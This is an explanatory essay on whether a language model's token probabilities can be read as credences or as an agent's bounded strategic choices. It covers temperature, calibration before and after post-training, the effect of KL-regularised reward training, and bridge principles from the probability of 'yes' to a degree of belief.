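# Whether a language model's token probabilities can be read as beliefs or as bounded reasoning about other agents

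## What is a token probability, and what would make it a belief?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every unit of text, or token, that could come next. A chatbot writes by repeating this operation. The probabilities resemble degrees of confidence, and many researchers treat them that way. They ask a model a question and report the probability of "yes" as the strength of the model's belief. Others, who study models in games and bargaining, treat the same probabilities as the choices of an agent that thinks a few steps ahead about what other agents will do. Whether either treatment is right depends on what the probabilities are, what a belief is, and what evidence could connect the two.

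### From scores to text

A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and its last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each one. Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes every value positive and the total 1.

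Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after the words "Tomorrow the weather will be" the model gives "wet" a logit of 2, "dry" a logit of 1 and "mild" a logit of 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Since exp(u + c) equals exp(c) × exp(u), the factor exp(c) appears in each numerator and in the denominator, and it cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "wet" is 1 higher than the logit for "dry", "wet" is 2.72 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, equals the difference between the two logits.

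Token probabilities are hard to read as confidence because the softmax makes them sum to 1. If three candidates have equal logits and share all the probability, each gets a third, whether all three are excellent or dreadful. The probabilities can reflect that every candidate is poor only if another token, such as the first word of "I don't know", gets some of the probability.

The software that runs the model usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature, written τ, before it applies the softmax:

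pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The effect on the three weather words, in rounded figures, is as follows.

| Temperature | "wet" | "dry" | "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature towards zero pushes the most likely token's probability towards 1, and raising it brings the probabilities of all tokens closer to equal. Whoever runs the model picks the temperature, and changing it from 1 to 0.5 doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. So a person who reads 0.67, the probability at temperature 1, as the model's confidence in rain needs to explain why the right figure isn't 0.87, the probability at 0.5. The usual answer is that training scored the model's predictions at temperature 1. That is a reason to prefer 1, but it concerns predicting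 text.

To write, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where "Charles" is likely to come first and "Darwin" then becomes the likely next token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Charles" had a probability of 0.9, and "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 after it, the full name would have a probability of 0.855. Always taking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, yields generic and repetitive prose. Drawing strictly by the probabilities produces some weird sentences, Jurafsky and Martin explain, because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are individually improbable but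 together are drawn often enough to matter. Lowering the temperature is one compromise between these two methods.

A model can also write "70%" when asked how likely rain is. This verbalised probability is easy to confuse with the probabilities of tokens and continuations, but *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) rightly treats it as a separate channel. The characters "70%" are themselves tokens with their own probabilities. A model might print "70%" on one run in five and "60%" or "80%" on most of the others, in which case the string "70%" has a probability of 0.2, which is not an estimate of the chance of rain.

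Researchers cannot always see the token probabilities. Some vendors return their logarithms, or "logprobs", through a programming interface; *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek. A logprob of about −0.4 corresponds to the 0.67 of "wet". These interfaces cover only the sequence the model generated, out of a very large number it could have generated.

### Base models and post-trained models

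Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty they minimise is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the weather example, the penalty would be 0.4 if the next token were "wet" and 2.4 if it were "mild".

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because questions in documents often come in lists. A post-trained model has had further training, typically on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on people's judgements of which of two responses is better or on some other reward. Public chatbots are post-trained. The further training changes the probabilities and perhaps what they estimate, so a finding about a base model may not hold for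 the chatbot made from it.

Many post-trained models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on various logical and relational reasoning tasks. The chain is made of sampled tokens, like the rest of the output, so the probability of the final answer is conditional on the particular reasoning the model sampled.

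### Credence, coherence and calibration

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A person who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. The proposition is either true or false, and it is the same whether she states it in English or Dutch. A language model assigns token probabilities to pieces of text. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper on this question, states that "those probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of belief". Token probabilities can be described as beliefs only if something links them to credences in propositions.

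Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of how incoherent credences can lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. If her credences guide her betting, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 whether or not the proposition is true.

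The softmax makes a language model's probabilities add up to 1 only across the possible next tokens at one point in one text, so its answers to different questions can still be incoherent. For example, a model asked whether it will rain tomorrow might give "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25. Asked in a fresh conversation whether it will stay dry, it might give "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.70. Each distribution adds up to 1, but together they assign 0.75 to rain and 0.30 to no rain, which add up to 1.05. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model's probabilities are coherent across questions.

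A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration does not guarantee that her forecasts are informative. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster's predictions are useless for deciding which days to take an umbrella.

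The Brier score is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The forecaster who is always right scores 0, and the one who always announces 50% scores 0.25. Foster and Hart use the fact that the score is a sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each announced probability is from the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed those days were, which reflects the forecaster's knowledge of the weather. A third forecaster who announced 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one would be badly calibrated, since it rains on all of her 75% days. But she sorts the days perfectly, and her Brier score of 0.0625 is lower, and so better, than that of the calibrated forecaster who always announces 50%.

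Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. This makes calibration look like even weaker evidence of knowledge. A language model could likewise be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions by assigning "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, which would give no information about which answers are correct.

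### What would make the number a belief

A printed table of rainfall frequencies can be coherent and calibrated without believing anything, because its numbers play no role in guiding what the table does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes such a role among its four requirements for calling something in a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, meaning that the model draws on the representation to work out its output. Each requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The paper applies them to states inside the network, not to its output probabilities, so on this account a token probability would at best be a sign of a belief held elsewhere in the model.

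Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the standard ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. We can offer a person either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which she takes. We can also pay her by the Brier score, so that she expects to earn most by reporting her actual credence. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models show little behaviour beyond producing token distributions. They were writing about the models of 2024, and systems that now carry out long tasks with software tools leave a much richer record of choices, though the problem with payment remains.

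The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and as a by-product we form true beliefs in many domains. A network that has to predict text about the world might likewise come to represent which sentences are true. This reply seems sound, but it shows only that a language model could have beliefs and leaves open whether any model does.

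Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when scientists ascribe a credence to a model, they generally mean it literally and so could be wrong. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, current techniques may fail to track them, in which case most published figures for a model's confidence are false.

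### Three readings of the same number

Anna and a language model play a game in which each chooses "left" or "right" without communicating, and both win a prize if their choices match. The prompt explains the rules, and the model's next-token distribution assigns a probability of 0.7 to "left" and 0.3 to "right". What does the 0.7 mean?

A 70% probability on "left" may be a forecast of text, meaning that about 70% of all the documents that might begin this way continue with "left". It would be evidence for this reading if the model's probabilities matched the frequencies of continuations in unseen text from the same sources as its training data.

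A token probability may be a credence about the world, such as 0.7 confidence that Anna will choose "left". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that this should be distinguished from a prediction of text. Evidence for a credence would be a probability that stays stable when the prompt is reworded, is consistent with the model's probabilities for related propositions, changes when relevant information is added to the prompt, and predicts what the model goes on to write and do.

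The 0.7 may instead be the probability with which an agent responding to Anna chooses "left". In economists' models of such agents, players choose better options more often but not always (quantal response), or reason only a limited number of steps about each other (level-k reasoning). Evidence for this reading would be token probabilities that shift with the prizes, and with what the prompt reveals about Anna, by the amounts these economic models predict, in games whose solutions are not in the training data. On this reading, 0.7 is not the credence that Anna will choose "left", since a fairly confident but erratic player and a less confident but steadier one could both choose "left" 70% of the time.

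Much of the obvious evidence doesn't show whether a token probability is a forecast of text, a belief, or the result of reasoning about another player. If the prompt adds that Anna always chooses "right", the probability of "left" should fall on all three readings, because people in documents respond to such news, believers revise their beliefs, and players adjust their play. The text that a model learns to predict comes from writers who had beliefs and played games, so a good enough forecast of that text will show signs of both. Cases where the readings predict different probabilities are more informative. For example, a model could be given a quiz transcript in which a contestant has answered nineteen easy questions wrongly, and continue it from the twentieth question. The model should give more probability to another wrong answer if it is forecasting the text, but to the right answer if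 its probabilities are beliefs about the world.

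## What does training make the probabilities estimate?

In the quiz example, a good forecast of the transcript and a sound belief about the twentieth answer require different probabilities. What developers train a model to do determines which of the two its output is closer to. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers confuse three possible targets for a probability over answers: how often people write each answer, which single answer is best, and how likely the described events are. A model could match one target perfectly and look badly wrong to someone who expected another.

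### Three targets

Let x be a prompt and y a possible answer to it.

The distribution of text, p_text(y | x), is the frequency with which y follows x in the source of the training data. Estimating it means finding a model whose probabilities match those frequencies.

A response predictor is a function f that returns one answer, f(x), for each prompt x. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best predictor always returns the answer most likely to be right.

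The event distribution, p_event(y | x), gives the probability that what y describes happens in the circumstances x describes. The training data provide only indirect evidence about these probabilities, through what people chose to write.

Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads on 60% of tosses, but 70% of the written reports of its tosses say heads. An ideal text predictor that continues "The coin landed on" should give "heads" a probability of 0.7. A model that has to call the next toss, and is marked right or wrong, should say "heads" with probability 1. If it says "heads" with probability q, its chance of being right is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is 0.52 when q is 0.6 and reaches its maximum of 0.6 when q is 1. A model that has to report the chance of heads should write "60%".

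The prompt alone can change what a model's probabilities should estimate. Wagner and Abend use the example of the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which a model might continue with "are" or "is". If 80% of writers continue with "are", a model completing the phrase should give "are" a probability of 0.8. But if the prompt quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" is the right answer and should get a probability near 1. Some earlier researchers expected the same probabilities in both cases and treated the difference as a fault in the model.

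### What pretraining recovers

Pretraining aims at the distribution of text, and the coin shows why. If "heads" is the next token in 70% of the relevant documents, a model that gives it probability q pays an average penalty of

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7, where the penalty is 0.611. The penalty is 0.632 at q = 0.6, the coin's true chance of heads. It is infinite at q = 1, because the model then assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs. Pretraining therefore penalises a model more for giving the coin's true chance than for giving 0.7.

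The same holds for any number of answers. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, equals a constant that depends only on the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. For two distributions p and q, this divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the penalty is lowest when the model reproduces the text's frequencies exactly.

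Those frequencies differ from frequencies in the world because people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. More text of the same kind would only make the model reproduce this reporting bias more exactly. Mistaken opinions also skew the frequencies. In a 2022 survey that Wagner and Abend use, roughly one in ten American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that matched that population would give a flat Earth a probability of about 0.1, an absurd credence for anything with access to the evidence.

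In some text the two distributions nearly coincide. The letter printed after "Answer:" in an exam key is almost always correct, so predicting it requires estimating which answer is correct. A network that can't work out every answer gets the lowest loss by assigning each letter a probability equal to how often that letter is right among the questions it can't tell apart. We should therefore expect a base model to be well calibrated on exam questions whether its probabilities are forecasts of text or beliefs about the answers.

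### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Murray Shanahan's objection that a bare language model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences rests largely on this account of pretraining. Someone who asks a base model who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words tend to follow that question in human writing. On this view, a high probability for "Neil" is information about that writing, whereas a person's belief about the Moon landing is right or wrong depending on what happened.

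The training penalty gives some support to Herrmann and Levinstein's reply that a network may come to track facts in order to predict text. On a four-option exam, the penalty per answer is 1.39 for a model that spreads its probability evenly and 0.11 for one that puts 0.9 on the correct letter. On questions missing from its training data, a model can reduce its penalty from 1.39 to 0.11 only by using something that correlates with the correct answer.

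Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a more exact argument of this kind about calibration. If a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it puts 70% on its favoured answer, it could reduce its training loss by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions. They prove that the model's confidence in its favoured answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. To make the adjustment in this example, the network must have information, before it starts to answer, about how likely it is to give its favoured answer in any wording.

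This is evidence that next-token training can produce more than word-by-word habits, though the model needs information only about its own answers and needn't know which answer is correct. A network might well represent that most bananas are yellow and still give "green" a high probability, because writers mention green. So the reply answers Shanahan's claim that a predictor of text cannot track facts, but it does not make the output probability a credence. Philosophers and linguists still dispute whether anything can learn about the world from text alone.

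### What reward training does to the numbers

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, usually keeps the cross-entropy penalty but changes the training text, so the model learns the distribution of a collection in which bad answers are rare. Reward training changes the target. A reward scores one response at a time, as Wagner and Abend stress, so a model collects the most reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

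Developers generally hold the model back by charging it for moving away from the model they started with. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the reason as preventing "language drift", in which the output stops resembling ordinary language. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the model in training, r(x,y) for the reward and β for the strength of the charge. Training then tries to maximise

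Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the sum runs over all responses y. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms of the solution and rearrange, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the quantity to be maximised into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the best the model can do.

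In the coin example, the starting model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7, as the text does. If a correct call earns a reward of 1 and a wrong call earns 0, the expected rewards are 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". With β = 0.1, "heads" gets a weight of 0.7 × exp(6) and "tails" a weight of 0.3 × exp(4). The first weight is about 17 times the second, so the probability of "heads" rises from 0.70 to about 0.95.

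That 0.95 matches neither the frequency of heads in text nor the coin's chance of heads. It depends partly on β, a setting that the developers chose, so it is not purely a measure of the model's confidence. With the same rewards, β = 1 would give 0.74 and β = 0.01 would give practically 1.

The chance of heads can still be recovered in principle. Reward training adds the difference in expected reward, divided by β, to the model's log-odds for heads, raising them from 0.85 to 2.85. Someone who knew the starting probabilities and β could work back to a reward difference of 0.2, and from there to a 60% chance of heads, but chatbot users know neither. When the reward comes from people's preferences, the same calculation reveals only how much raters would like each response.

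If π₀ gives every response the same probability, the formula is the standard economic model of quantal response, which lends some support to reading post-trained probabilities as an agent's choices. But training stops short of this optimum, and not every method uses this penalty, so the formula is a better guide to which way training shifts the probabilities than to how far.

### Calibration before and after post-training

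In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several collections of multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters and compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Changing the format by replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, although the model had the same knowledge.

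Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These models appeared very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

The formula for π* suggests how a single temperature could undo much of the effect of reward training. Take a question with two possible answers and a starting model that gives the right probability, p, to the first. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds. Unless p is close to 0 or 1, 2p − 1 is roughly half the original log-odds, so training multiplies the log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β). Dividing by a temperature of that size nearly reverses the change. With β = 1/3, that temperature is 2.5. Training raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.96, and the temperature brings it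 back to 0.78. However, Kadavath and colleagues rewarded their models for being helpful and harmless, so this can be only part of the explanation. They also warn that heavier training might do damage that no temperature can repair.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same contrast in a leading commercial model. It plots the probabilities of the answer letters A to D against accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training reduced its calibration significantly.

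More recent measurements agree with the early ones and separate causes that those left mixed together. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. It tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once with the chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. It measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to fuller bins.

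| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy by almost 4 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another point. But the average calibration error also rose, from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training and then to 0.22 with the chat format. The increase in error ranged from less than twofold for the larger Llama to sevenfold for the smaller Gemma, so no general correction will make post-trained probabilities accurate.

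Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test from single-token multiple-choice answers to free text. They sampled 50 responses to each question, used another model or a simple rule to group those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

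One comparison in that study isolates the training method. From a single Mistral base model, other developers had made one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only from training with cross-entropy or a similar penalty. The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model can't predict its final answer at the start. On mathematics problems, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

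Wagner and Abend think much of this literature makes a category error. If a post-trained model's task is to give the best response, its probabilities should concentrate on that response and shouldn't be expected to match the chance that it is right. The way developers score models also favors committing to an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better policy.

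This defence of the model is fair, and it strengthens the case against reading post-trained probabilities as credences. But it can't explain failures when the best response is itself a random draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3. It answered "A" in all 200 calls. When asked to flip a coin, it said "heads" in 85% of calls.

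Jang and colleagues traced this tendency through the training of OLMo-2, a model whose intermediate versions are public. They measured the distance between the distribution they requested and the one the model produced, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A Mistral model with no RLHF stage similarly matched the requested distributions less well than its base model. So reward cannot be the only cause, and learning from curated responses also seems to narrow the output.

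Some of the damage to calibration can be reversed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares several training methods and finds that calibration is worst after DPO and best after fine-tuning that targets it directly. Changing the temperature takes less compute than fine-tuning but often helps less. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the error of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model falls from 0.32 at temperature 1 to 0.25 at temperature 3, and to between 0.12 and 0.14 with fine-tuning. Changing the temperature cannot correct a reported probability of exactly 1, which stays at 1 at any temperature. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a probability of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%.

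### Asking the model to state the probability

Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write the probability in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. The abstract of the conference version, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls it "the only theoretically sound method". They argue that it removes the conflict between the best response and the event probability. If the question is how likely heads is, "60%" is the accurate answer, and a model that maximises accuracy should give it.

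One objection is that the reporting bias that affected "heads" can also affect "60%", because the model learned to write both from text. A base model that writes "60%" is predicting how people write percentages, and people overstate their confidence, favour round numbers and seldom check their estimates against outcomes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may be overconfident in words because they imitate these habits.

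Wagner and Abend can reply that a developer can train the stated figure towards the right target without making the model's answers less decisive. Suppose reward training penalises the model by the Brier score of the probability it writes. For the coin, the average penalty is 0.40 if the model always writes "100%", 0.25 if it writes "70%", and 0.24, the minimum, if it writes "60%". The same optimisation that drove the token probability of "heads" towards 1 now pushes the stated figure towards the true chance. Developers have begun to train models in this way. *CALIBER* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters that write their confidence between special tags, and compares rewards for correct answers alone with rewards that also score the stated confidence.

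Without such training, the percentages a model states can be very poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their models each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. In the chat format, the calibration error of the stated percentages averaged 0.61. Since only one option in four is right, a model that wrote "100%" every time would score 0.75. The researchers also asked whether each option was correct and measured the probability of the token "true". This method had an average error of 0.29 and did better than the stated percentages for all six models. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which come from a different task, but the two methods can be compared directly with each other, and the result goes against Wagner and Abend's recommendation. The stated percentages also averaged 18 points higher when the prompt presented an answer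 as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

Other results support the recommendation. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. GPT-4o could not produce a 70/30 split but described it correctly, though it only had to repeat the figures in the prompt. Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test. They took 100 opinion questions that Pew Research Center had asked Americans and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different people. The pooled answers differed from the real results by a distance of 0.46, on the same scale as before. When the model instead stated the whole distribution of answers in one reply, the distance fell to 0.22.

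Wagner and Abend concede that current models may state probabilities badly, and they attribute this to a lack of knowledge or skill that better training can fix. They seem right about what the stated probabilities are supposed to estimate. But asking a model for a percentage does not by itself make it estimate events rather than forecast text, so how far to trust the answer depends on whether its developers ever scored such answers against actual outcomes. Even well-calibrated answers might have no bearing on the model's later choices.

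## How can a probability over tokens be turned into a degree of belief in a proposition?

Since token probabilities attach to strings and credences to propositions, anyone who wants to report a model's credence needs a rule that takes the probabilities of strings and returns a number for the proposition. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. They reject every candidate they examine, including one that Thomas Hofweber, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal defend in *Are language models rational?*

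### What it means to report a credence

Keeling and Street defend their semantic claim, that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, by ruling out two other readings. Researchers who write that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* could be using shorthand for the probability of some token. But then they would only attribute confidence about which token comes next, whereas they actually attribute confidence about films and much else. They could also mean that they have extracted a usefully calibrated number. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and that they warn that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model might have its own confidence, which it could misreport.

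Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences. In arguing for it, they set aside what models say about themselves, because models learn to mimic human reports. A more promising argument starts from what models can do. A model that navigates a simulated environment through typed commands and then describes its layout may do so because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same performance. Researchers can also use a network's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true, but the network might hold that information in some form other than graded belief.

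Their epistemic claim is that current techniques may fail to track any credences models have. This claim rests partly on the randomness of the percentages that models state. Their doubts about output probabilities depend on the rule used to convert those probabilities into credences.

### From "yes" to a credence

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is it the case that it will rain tomorrow?" The model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.45 and other affirmatives, such as "yeah" and "sure", a total of 0.15. It assigns "no" 0.20, other negatives 0.05, "probably" 0.10, and irrelevant replies 0.05. Four simple rules for converting these probabilities into a credence in rain give four different results.

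| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" alone | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All affirmatives | 0.45 + 0.15 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" | 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Affirmatives as a share of affirmatives and negatives | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.71 |

What Hofweber and colleagues call the Minimal Assent Connection starts from the probability of "yes" alone. Both they and Keeling and Street object that this makes the credence too low, because it leaves out "sure", which also affirms the proposition.

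Keeling and Street's Additive Bridge Principle sets a model's credence in a proposition equal to the total probability of all the replies that affirm it. They object that models also give some probability to replies that neither affirm nor deny the proposition, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no will not add up to 1. The problem is worse for a model that often declines to answer. If it refuses with probability 0.90, affirms with probability 0.08 and denies with probability 0.02, the principle gives it a credence of 0.08 in rain, although it is four times as likely to affirm rain as to deny it.

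Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide by the total for affirmatives and negatives. If as(p) is the probability of assenting to p and ds(p) the probability of dissenting, the model's credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This gives 0.71 in the rain example and 0.80 for the model that often refuses. The affirmatives include phrases of several tokens, such as "I couldn't agree more". Telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no" would be easier, but that instruction changes the prompt, and Hofweber and colleagues want a rule that applies to any model as it stands. As a practical approximation, they accept the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Nobody can compute the full sum because there are infinitely many ways to affirm something in more than one token, as Keeling and Street point out.

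### Hedges and rewordings

Keeling and Street examine the same formula, which they call the Normalised Bridge Principle, and object that it discards hedged answers such as "probably" as well as irrelevant words such as "triangle". "Probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition. If the probability of "yes" is relevant because of what "yes" means, the probabilities of these words should be relevant too. In the rain example, counting "probably" as an affirmative raises the credence only from 0.71 to 0.74, but the omission can matter far more. A model that replied "probably" 98% of the time, "yes" 1.9% and "no" 0.1% would be assigned a credence of 0.95 based on just 2% of its replies.

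Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out of their measure of credence. A model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is very high, and they want researchers to be able to test whether models do this. The test would be partly circular if "I am certain" itself counted towards the credence. This is a good reason to exclude hedges, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies are a fair sample of the model's confidence.

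One could try to repair the rule by giving each word a value, say 1 for "yes", 0.7 for "probably" and 0 for "no", and averaging the values, weighted by probability. Keeling and Street doubt that any such combination works, because the probability of a word and the confidence the word expresses are separate scales. The average would give the same score, 0.7, to a model that always replied "probably" and to one that replied "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest, even though the first consistently expresses moderate confidence and the second switches between two definite answers.

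Even under a rule that dealt with every reply, the credence would depend on how the question is worded. Models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the two questions mean the same thing. Hofweber and colleagues fix the wording as "Is it the case that p?", which makes the credence well defined. But they give no reason to think that this wording measures the model's confidence better than another would.

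### Asking the negated question

Now suppose someone asks the model, in a fresh conversation, "Is it the case that it will not rain tomorrow?" Affirmative replies have a total probability of 0.32, negative replies 0.48 and other replies 0.20. The additive rule gives a credence of 0.32 in no rain, and the renormalised rule gives 0.32/0.80, or 0.40. The credences in rain and no rain then add up to 0.92 under the additive rule and 1.11 under the renormalised one, rather than 1.

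Neither total has to be 1, because each prompt gets its own distribution and renormalising works on one prompt at a time. Hofweber and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because people can have incoherent credences and a good definition of credence must allow for that. They are right, but a total of 1.11 is still hard to interpret. The model may have incoherent beliefs, or it may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which would raise the share of "yes" both times.

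According to Hofweber and colleagues, whether a model *ought* to be coherent depends on whether its internal states aim at truth. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. A base model's states are correct to the extent that they help predict text, even if they include a model of the world, since an inaccurate but simpler world model might predict the text better. The text contradicts itself, so a base model has no obligation to be coherent.

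Further training can change the function of the states. Hofweber and colleagues mention human feedback that rewards truthful answers, perception through a camera, and pretraining on text that developers select because it is true. They acknowledge that human feedback is tied less closely to truth, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If a model does aim at truth, an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998 applies to it. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however things turn out.

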